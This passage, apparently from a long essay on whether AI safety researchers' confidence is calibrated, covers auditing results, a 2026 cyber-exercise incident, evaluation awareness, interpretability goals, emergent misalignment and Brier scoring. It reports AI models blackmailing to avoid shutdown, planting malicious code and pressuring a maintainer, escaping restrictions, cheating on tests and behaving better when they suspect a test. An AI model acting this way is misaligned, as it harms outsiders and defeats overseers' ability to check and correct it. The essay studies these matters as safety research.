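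A lie detector would also have to work when lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged answers are deceptive, though someone who had heard only that the probe was 95% accurate would expect a flagged answer to be a lie. The probe might still be useful, because people could examine 5,090 answers instead of 100,000.

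Another mistake from McDermott's paper, listed in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, is to find faults in the first version of a program and then write as if the second version, meant to fix them, had already been built. A safety team does the same if it lists the attacks its monitor misses as work for the next release, and then makes plans that rely on that release. McDermott expected that a close look at other fields would reveal faults as serious as those in AI research.

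### Scores that need a known answer

Some stand-ins are available only where the original problem is absent. Leike counts several areas of alignment research as measurable because they use a score called "performance gap recovered". Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, as a rehearsal for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. They then compare the result with the weak model and with a strong model that they trained on correct answers:

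> performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught correctly − weak model)

If a weak teacher scores 60%, the strong model it trains scores 80%, and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 90%, then the teacher's student has recovered (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 67%, of the gap. This would show that a strong model can do better than its teacher. But researchers need the correct answers to calculate the percentage, and they won't have them when they supervise superhuman systems. The 67% applies to those systems only if tasks that people can check resemble tasks that they can't. A team could look for evidence of this by seeing whether the percentage recovered falls as the tasks get harder to check.

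### Leike and Hubinger on the same evidence

Leike and Hubinger know the same Anthropic models well, but they draw different conclusions from how those models have turned out. Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Hubinger published his essay two months earlier.

Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. Anthropic gives an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a system that will soon be shut down unless it harms people. The auditing model tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and a third model grades the conversation. Between May and November 2025, the misalignment scores of successive Claude models fell. Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and Opus 4.5 did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level as Opus 4.5.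 Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure available, and he says that other tests and users' impressions are consistent with its results.

He considers the success of simple remedies the most important lesson. Earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic produced some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, which it calls agentic misalignment, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate was close to zero. That is strong evidence that developers can remove a behaviour once they have found it. It does not show that models working as agents are no longer misaligned, although the name could suggest this. Showing that would require tests on behaviours that the new data did not target.

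Hubinger and Leike agree that most current models are pretty well aligned, and that nobody has solved the problem of supervising superhuman systems. Leike describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode". Both want models to take over much of the research. They disagree about what to infer from success with current models. Leike expects the change from today's models to an automated alignment researcher to consist of many small improvements, so developers can adjust their safeguards along the way. Hubinger thinks that success with problems people can check is only weak evidence about problems they can't check.

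He gives two main reasons. First, a person who spots a fault in a model's work has a correct answer to train towards, but supervisors lack that answer when the system is smarter than they are. Second, misaligned models have so far been easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning text and misbehaved in obviously artificial scenarios. More capable models may hide misalignment better.

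In early 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways in which training might produce dangerous goals, each with a probability that it would be a catastrophic problem:

| Possible source of dangerous goals | Hubinger's estimate in 2024 | What he thought by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely; now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | Developers have met only the easy version |
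| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world | 20–25% | Developers have barely met it |

The last of these worries him most. A company might train a model to run a business over months, and accumulating money and influence would help it succeed. Enough training of this kind might give the model lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals, and further training on results would not correct them. When he wrote, developers had done little training on tasks like this, so he could not tell from the good audit scores whether the argument was right.

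Bayes' rule shows how much the scores should count. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment will stay manageable and that it will become very hard once people can't check the work. Today's models might have a 90% chance of behaving well in the first case and a 70% chance in the second. Seeing them behave well would then raise the probability that alignment stays manageable from 50% to only about 56%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56. For the same scores to raise it much more, Leike would need a reason to think that hard problems would already have shown up.

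Some future observations would be much more informative. Leike's view would gain support if models trained heavily on months-long tasks kept behaving well when they had no reason to suspect a test, and if audit scores predicted which models later caused trouble in real use. Hubinger's view would gain support if a model passed its audits and researchers then examined its internal workings and found that it had been hiding other goals. Hubinger proposes looking for such evidence deliberately, by training small experimental models on long tasks to see whether hidden misalignment appears.

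### Whether pessimists have taken account of good news

Garriga-Alonso objects that the pessimists' predictions failed. He says they expected AI to pass through the human range of intelligence almost at once and to pursue its goals ruthlessly. Instead, progress has been gradual, and models behave much like the people whose writing they learned from. He thinks this should lower confidence in their whole theory.

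How far a pessimist should move depends on what she predicted before she saw the models. In the last calculation, good behaviour had a 70% chance even if alignment would later become very hard. If she had put that chance at 20%, her probability that alignment stays manageable should rise from 50% to 82%. A pessimist who expected bad behaviour, and now says her theory always allowed for good behaviour, is avoiding that update. Hubinger has a good answer to this charge. He argued in 2023 that training on prediction alone was unlikely to produce a misaligned agent, he lowered his estimate when the evidence agreed, and most of his concern was already about long tasks.

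Optimists can also revise their estimates too far. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the odds fall by a factor of about 12. To justify that change, the evidence would have to be about 12 times as probable if AI doesn't cause extinction as if it does. Good behaviour from current models is weaker evidence than that on Hubinger's account, though Dalrymple may have had other reasons.

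Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to help align the next, slightly more capable one. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but replies that if capability grows exponentially, the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. A misaligned model might also sabotage the research and align its successor to itself, and then nobody would learn from the failure. Each handover from one model to the next also adds risk. If each of ten handovers had a 95% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed would be about 60%.

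Yudkowsky's comment on the same essay is far more pessimistic. Hubinger had written that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would want after ideal reflection, he would probably choose Claude. Yudkowsky answered that Claude had covered no more than "one millionth" of the distance to a typical human. He recalled BACON, a simple program that searched for numerical patterns in data. Its builders named it after the philosopher Francis Bacon and thought very highly of it. The example is a fair warning that researchers overrate their progress. But Yudkowsky's figure comes from a theory about what Claude would want if it were vastly more capable, and he names no behaviour by a current model that would change it. Anyone who gives a model's good behaviour no weight as evidence also has to disregard its bad behaviour, or explain why the two should be treated differently.

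### The UK incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs. The models took 19 such actions in total, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

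According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

AISI had not instructed the models to leave outsiders alone. It told Cyber Daily that it had not been clear that "models with alignment training" needed such instructions. AISI may have been relying on how earlier models behaved rather than on the name "alignment training". Either way, everyone knew what the training was for, but nobody had established that it covered this situation.

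In August, AISI did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They gave Mythos 5 increasing amounts of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Given enough of this information, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces of information. When they also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

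Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. For some models, the size of the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. A developer who asked a model about harm to test whether it avoids harm would have recorded a pass.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, again in simulation, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They read the models' reasoning text to see why the models didn't try in the other runs.

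| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
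| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. If the reasoning text is accurate, GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a way to succeed, and a more capable version might not stop. A critic also can't assume from GPT-6 Astra's high score that it would attack real people 32% of the time, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

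The incident gives some support to both Leike and Hubinger. The rate of attempts fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the later Claude models, which fits Leike's view that developers can correct faults once they find them. But Mythos 5 came after the models whose audit scores encouraged him. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training for task completion contributed, though they call their evidence indirect. Their suspicion is close to Hubinger's worry about long tasks, but they saw signs that the model was determined to finish its assignment, not that it was pursuing secret goals.

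### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, while AISI could not rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test.

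Opus 5.5 is the clearest example of the difficulty, because it never attacked in the replays of the incident. After reading its reasoning text, Järviniemi and colleagues thought part of its improvement over earlier Claude models might come from suspecting an alignment test more often, since models that suspected one generally did not attack.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, then

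> measured rate = share of runs without suspicion × rate of misbehaviour in those runs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model suspects a test in 95% of runs and behaves well in all of them. The measured rate of misbehaviour can't exceed 5%, even if the model misbehaves every time it suspects nothing, and a measured rate of 3% could reflect misbehaviour in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing. Under these conditions, a low score alone can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. The distortion may be smaller in a real model, which may consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting on it.

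Looking only at the runs in which the model does not suspect a test is of limited help, because 100 runs would include only about five of them. A model that misbehaves in half of such runs would still behave well in all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

Changing the awareness itself is more informative, and Leike reports one case. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed training data that was causing much of the model's evaluation awareness. The model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If awareness had been suppressing misbehaviour, the less aware model should have scored worse. Leike concluded that awareness had a fairly minor effect compared with the progress of 2025. The result is good evidence for that model, although removing the data may have changed other things too. It doesn't show whether the same is true of the newer models in the UK scenarios.

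AISI describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent", and notes that it is much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than what it can do. A single success is enough to prove that a model can do something, but testers can't prove that it will never misbehave, however many tests it passes. Developers also depend on monitoring models in use, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

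### What would show that a claim is wishful

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", and the same kinds of evidence are useful for judging people. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each appeared. Every one they found favored the conclusion that let the attack continue, namely that the maintainer was simulated. Lack of ability didn't explain the errors, since less capable Claude models made fewer of them. The model also called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence for this had not improved.

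By this standard, optimism about alignment does not by itself show that Leike's belief is wishful. A critic would have to show that his mistakes consistently favoured good news, for example that he examined bad audit results closely but accepted good ones at once, or that he grew more confident without new results. His essay contains some evidence against this. He reports that his team made little progress on tasks without clear answers, and that earlier in 2025 he was worried enough about this to write an internal memo. Anthropic's view that better training explains the newer models' behaviour would be wishful if the company could separate the effects of training from those of evaluation awareness but chose not to.

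Hubinger's claim that the hard cases are still to come would also be suspect if he redefined "hard" every time a model passed. Readers can check this against his 2024 list. If developers train models extensively on long tasks and the models stay aligned even where nobody could have caught them misbehaving, he should lower his highest estimate, as he has already lowered his lowest.

Developers can also test their own welcome results. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This wider search also found all four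 known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have found others. But four incidents is a small sample, and a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

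## How earlier forecasts about safety techniques turned out

If people who work on AI safety tend to believe what they hope, their past statements should have been too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. Several of those statements are now old enough to compare with what happened, but some were goals rather than forecasts. A goal states what someone will try to do, which may differ from what they expect to happen, so missing it shows bad judgement only if they expected to reach it.

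### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The company was optimistic but said that success was not guaranteed, and it gave no probability.

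Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Because the company had stopped carrying out the research plan in its original form, the episode is better evidence of whether such a plan is likely to be followed than of whether it is feasible.

The four years end in July 2027. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike still called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. But the automated researcher is much closer than it was in 2023. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks.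 Starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already measure them. They contrast this work with tasks like supervising systems that people can't check, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Those tasks are much closer to what OpenAI meant by the core problems. OpenAI therefore looks likely to miss its goal, although "core technical problems" is vague enough that someone could claim success after solving only some of them.

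### Reading the inside of a model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI".

Amodei's main evidence was the speed of recent progress. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it, and now researchers could do both. Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most. He also feared that AI might advance too quickly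 for interpretability to be ready in time.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

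*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translation tools. One copy of a language model turns a list of numbers from inside the model under study into a short description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the recovered numbers as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

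A tool could meet Amodei's goal by reliably detecting most of a model's problems, even if most of the model's mechanism remained unexplained. But such a tool would presumably be fit to serve as a main defence, and the existing tools are not. Anthropic has almost certainly missed the goal if "by 2027" meant by the start of the year, but it has another year if the phrase meant by the end. The forecast of five to ten years points to a date between 2030 and 2035.

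The change of direction is also weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. Lindsey gives reasons unrelated to how the older research was going. Newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more, and recent incidents have created a need for investigators who can find out why a model misbehaved. A team could move to urgent work even if its long-term project was going well. Still, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, away from what it called "ambitious reverse-engineering". Full understanding was probably harder to reach than these two leading teams had hoped, since both put aside the attempt.

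Interpretability researchers have also been too pessimistic at times. For several years, most of them thought that a model's individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, could not be interpreted because each seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, he estimated from preliminary audits of a modern language model that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job.

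Cammarata says that he and much of the field misread the early evidence. A well-known example seemed to show a network hiding the concept of a car among neurons for dogs, but he now thinks the network was not hiding anything. It was the only such example he and his colleagues published, and the only one he ever saw.

The two percentages come from different models, tools and definitions, and Cammarata calls his conclusion a working hypothesis. He also works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, so he has a motive to report good news. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In their tests, though, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Researchers may therefore have been too pessimistic about interpreting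 neurons while overestimating how soon doing so would make AI safe.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning" methods, which developers use to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead.

### A narrower goal that Anthropic met

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a goal with a much clearer test of success. It wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. For the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, the method had to work at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting it. Anthropic recorded the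 goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

Anthropic had said in advance what it would compare and by when, so this result is much easier to judge than the others. But the company assessed its own work, and "moderate confidence" could mean 50% or 75%. The task was also far easier than detecting most problems in a model, so meeting this goal early is little evidence about the larger goal.

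### The optimists of 2020

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published interviews with five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Shah put the chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention at 90%. Nobody can score this forecast yet. It has no deadline, and even a catastrophe would not refute it, because Shah allowed a 10% chance that things would go wrong. It also assumes no additional intervention, but many people have started working on AI safety since then, so a good outcome would not show what would have happened without them.

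Much of the optimism in these interviews did not depend on technical arguments about alignment. Shah's main reason for optimism was that people would probably fix problems as they came up. Christiano said that researchers often make no progress on a problem at first and then solve it within ten years. Hanson argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, and pointed to the speed of locomotives and the distribution of citations among scientific papers. The interviewers said that economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to judge some of these claims.

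Shah's argument is good even though it is not technical, because the record of how often people fix dangerous products before a disaster bears directly on his prediction. Christiano's is weaker, because the fact that other problems were solved in ten years is reassuring only if AI developers have ten years. Both said that seeing how institutions handled comparable problems could change their minds, which suggests that their views depended on evidence.

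All five optimists expected AI to develop without a sudden jump. The interviewers had the impression that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, expected human-level AI to arrive quickly and possibly abruptly, and expected developers to work around problems and redeploy their systems without really fixing them. The optimists have been closer to the truth so far on the speed of development.

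The evidence on whether developers fix problems is mixed. Anthropic removed the blackmail behavior it had found in its models. But according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. This is strong evidence against the idea that developers fix problems as they arise if OpenAI had noticed the early escapes; otherwise, it shows that developers can't fix problems they haven't noticed.

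### Warnings that did not come true

Leike wrote his 2025 memo to colleagues at Anthropic because the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were behaving badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, which Anthropic mostly brought down before release. By January 2026, later models behaved so much better that Leike said the memo "didn't age well".

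The memo is internal, so outsiders can't check what it predicted, for when, or how confidently. Leike may also have judged it too early. Six months later, in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code during the UK exercise, and OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got very wrong before she helped investigate that attack.

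A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance of serious deception if training continues unchanged. Her company changes the training and the deception doesn't appear. This doesn't test her forecast, which assumed unchanged training, but anyone who remembers only the warning will think she was wrong. Anthropic did change its training in 2025, though it is unclear whether Leike's memo contributed. Announcing a hopeful goal, by contrast, may make success more likely by attracting staff and money.

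One prediction that Garriga-Alonso holds against the pessimists of around 2022, that AI would pass through the human range of ability almost at once, has failed so far. Another, that AI would have ruthless goals, is harder to assess. Even Hubinger grants in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are pretty well aligned, so a pessimist who expected otherwise at this level of ability was wrong. But Yudkowsky's main prediction was about systems powerful enough to kill everyone. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional claim about AI more capable than any in use. Human survival so far is therefore no evidence against that claim, and the absence of a catastrophe is only slight evidence for Shah's 90%.

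### A result that experts did not expect

In February 2025 Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, for which they fine-tuned language models on computer code with security holes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Afterwards some of the models also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans.

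Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. This kept respondents from claiming afterwards that they had known all along. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents found the result highly unexpected, and calls this an alarming gap in researchers' understanding. Because the survey asked about surprise rather than probability, we can't tell from it how unlikely respondents thought the result was.

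How surprised the experts should have been depends on the size of the effect. A reader commenting on that follow-up work pointed out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 5.7% of the time on those they had fixed in advance. The 5.7% rate was hardly higher than the 5.2% for a version of GPT-4o that had been jailbroken instead.

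Turner, Soligo and colleagues obtained a much larger effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, with 99% of answers coherent. The best earlier open model had given misaligned answers 6% of the time, with 67% of answers coherent. The effect appeared in every model family they tried, and even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

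The critic replied that Turner, Soligo and colleagues had made the test easier to fail. The critic argued that bad medical advice is closer to bad relationship advice than bad code is, and that both the training and the test now consisted of people asking for advice. On this view, models generalise bad behaviour as they generalise anything else, and the results show how hard it is for misalignment to spread from one domain to another. The team answered that the disagreement was largely about what counts as "broad". They thought recommending the wrong vitamin was very different from telling a user to murder her husband. They also cited OpenAI work in which models that had learned to cheat at tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

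The evidence therefore supports a real effect, but its size depends heavily on the training data and the questions. The experts overestimated how safe narrow training is, but there is little reason to think they did so because they wanted it to be safe. Few people had any stake in whether training a model on bad code would lead it to give bad advice, and no accepted theory predicted that it would. The result may not be entirely bad news, because if bad behaviour spreads from narrow training, good behaviour might too.

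### How much nine statements can show

The table classifies the statements by kind and by the direction of any error.

| Statement | Kind | Position in December 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence in four years | Goal | Team disbanded; due July 2027 | Too hopeful, if missed |
| Amodei, 2025: reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Goal | Tools useful but not reliable enough | Probably too hopeful |
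| Amodei, 2025: an "MRI for AI" in five to ten years | Forecast | Due 2030–2035 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026: match the bug bounty by January 2027 | Goal, "moderate confidence" | Met about three months early | None, or slightly too cautious |
| Shah, 2020: 90% chance of safety without additional intervention | Probability | Unresolved | Unknown |
| Interpretability researchers, up to 2023: most neurons are unreadable | Belief | Most now seem readable | Too gloomy |
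| Leike, 2025: internal memo | Warning | Models improved, then serious incidents followed | Too gloomy at first, now unclear |
| Pessimists, around 2022: AI passes the human range almost at once | Undated forecast | Gradual so far | Too gloomy |
| Surveyed researchers, 2025: narrow training would not spread | Ratings of surprise | It can spread | Too hopeful |

If the doubtful cases count as errors, three statements were too hopeful and three too gloomy. Six errors are too few to show whether forecasts are more often wrong in one direction. Six errors would split evenly 31% of the time if both directions were equally likely, and 19% of the time if 70% of all errors were too hopeful. The even split is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

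Even this overstates the evidence, because the arithmetic is valid only for cases chosen at random. People remember these statements because they were bold or later became embarrassing. If ten of twenty statements were too hopeful and the other ten too gloomy, a critic of the optimists could list the first ten and a critic of the pessimists the rest, and both lists would be accurate. A fair test would need a list of statements compiled before the results were known.

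Goals are also hard to judge as forecasts, because a laboratory may not expect to meet them. If it sets ten goals and privately gives each a 30% chance, it should expect to miss seven, and missing seven would be a sign of good calibration. A company may announce an ambitious goal to attract recruits. In his essay, Amodei urges researchers to join the field and competitors to spend more on it, so his goal for 2027 may have been more ambitious than his actual forecast.

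An error in the hoped-for direction also doesn't show that hope caused it, since general overconfidence would produce the same error. Comparing one person's forecasts can help separate the two explanations. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he was very concerned about deploying it without better interpretability. If both forecasts proved too early, the likely cause would be a general tendency to expect technology too soon. If only the interpretability forecast did, hope would be a more plausible cause, though interpretability might simply have been harder to predict.

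Leike's statements allow another such comparison. He helped set the four-year goal in 2023, wrote a memo in 2025 that he soon considered too gloomy, and by January 2026 was more optimistic than he had ever been. He probably would not have written the memo if his hopes alone had determined his estimates. Those estimates might still have been too optimistic on average, but nobody can check that without knowing the probabilities he had in mind.

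## Methods for setting and checking confidence

Forecasters can let others check their judgement by attaching a number to a precise claim before the evidence arrives and grading it afterwards.

Suppose an AI company has built a probe that reads the internal activity of its coding agent and raises an alarm when the agent seems to be lying. The team that built the probe tells the board that it works, and the board has to decide how much to rely on it.

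### Stating a claim that can fail

"It works" is compatible with almost any result. If the detector catches half of all lies, its supporters can call that a success and its critics can call it a failure. A precise version would be:

> Between 1 March and 31 August 2027, during ordinary customer use of the company's coding agent, the detector will flag at least 90% of the agent's deceptive answers and at most 1% of its honest ones.

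This claim specifies a system, a condition, a date and two thresholds. The team should fix the thresholds before seeing the results, because afterwards people can raise or lower them to reach the conclusion they wanted about the detector.

The company must also decide how to determine which answers were deceptive. Auditors could examine a random sample of 20,000 answers and count an answer as deceptive if it contradicts the agent's own records. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the sample will contain about 20 deceptive answers, and the detector must flag at least 18 of them to pass. This is a weak test, because a detector that catches only 80% of deceptive answers would still pass about one time in five.

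### Starting from comparable cases

When a team estimates how likely its detector is to work, it is safer to start from how often similar detectors have succeeded, then adjust for what is special about this one, such as careful training data. The team knows its own detector well, so it will want to start from those merits instead.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier detectors. They had three language models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the characters' false answers with true answers the same models gave as ordinary assistants. They measured how often each detector rated a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On one model, most detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

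But a detector could get that score just by picking out the answers that came with instructions to play a character. When von Klinski and colleagues put the true and false answers under the same instructions, some detectors scored below 0.5. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it, and nearly all the detectors rated the wrong answer as more truthful. They had apparently learned to recognise obedience to instructions, which usually accompanies truth in their training data. All eight detectors failed at least one test.

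A simple way to turn this record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the cases observed:

> (0 successes + 1) ÷ (8 cases + 2) = 10%

Von Klinski and colleagues also built their own detector, which passed all their tests. A hopeful team would choose it as the comparable case. A critic would leave it out because its designers chose training data to remove the weaknesses they were testing for. Counting it as one success in nine cases raises the estimate to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%, so this dispute matters less than it might seem.

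The comparison has other flaws. The eight detectors use similar methods, so they count as fewer than eight separate cases. And a model that plays a flat-earther on request isn't clearly lying, so a detector might fail these tests and still catch ordinary deception. But *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another, particularly if nobody could infer the lie from the conversation alone. Past forecasts about safety techniques in general are also comparable cases, but too few have come due to help much.

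Suppose the team settles on a 10% probability that its detector is good enough to meet the claim, then tests it on three types of lie that were absent from the training data. Before running the test, the team judges that a good enough detector would pass 80% of the time, and one that isn't good enough would pass 20% of the time. If the detector passes, Bayes' rule raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The result is encouraging, but the board still has reason to expect that the detector will miss its target.

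### Grading forecasts with the Brier score

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

> Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. A forecaster's overall score is the average of the scores for all her forecasts.

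In Arnold's puzzle exercise, nine forecasts of about 70% all failed. Scored by squared error, each gets (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, which is also the average. Someone who knew nothing about the puzzles and said 50% every time would have gotten a better score of 0.25. The penalty is the same for excessive pessimism, so a critic who gives each of nine techniques a 30% chance also scores 0.49 if all nine succeed.

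Forecasters can't improve their expected score by shading their estimates. Suppose an event really has a 30% chance.

| Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.37 |

The honest forecast does best. Too much caution costs something, and so does too much hope.

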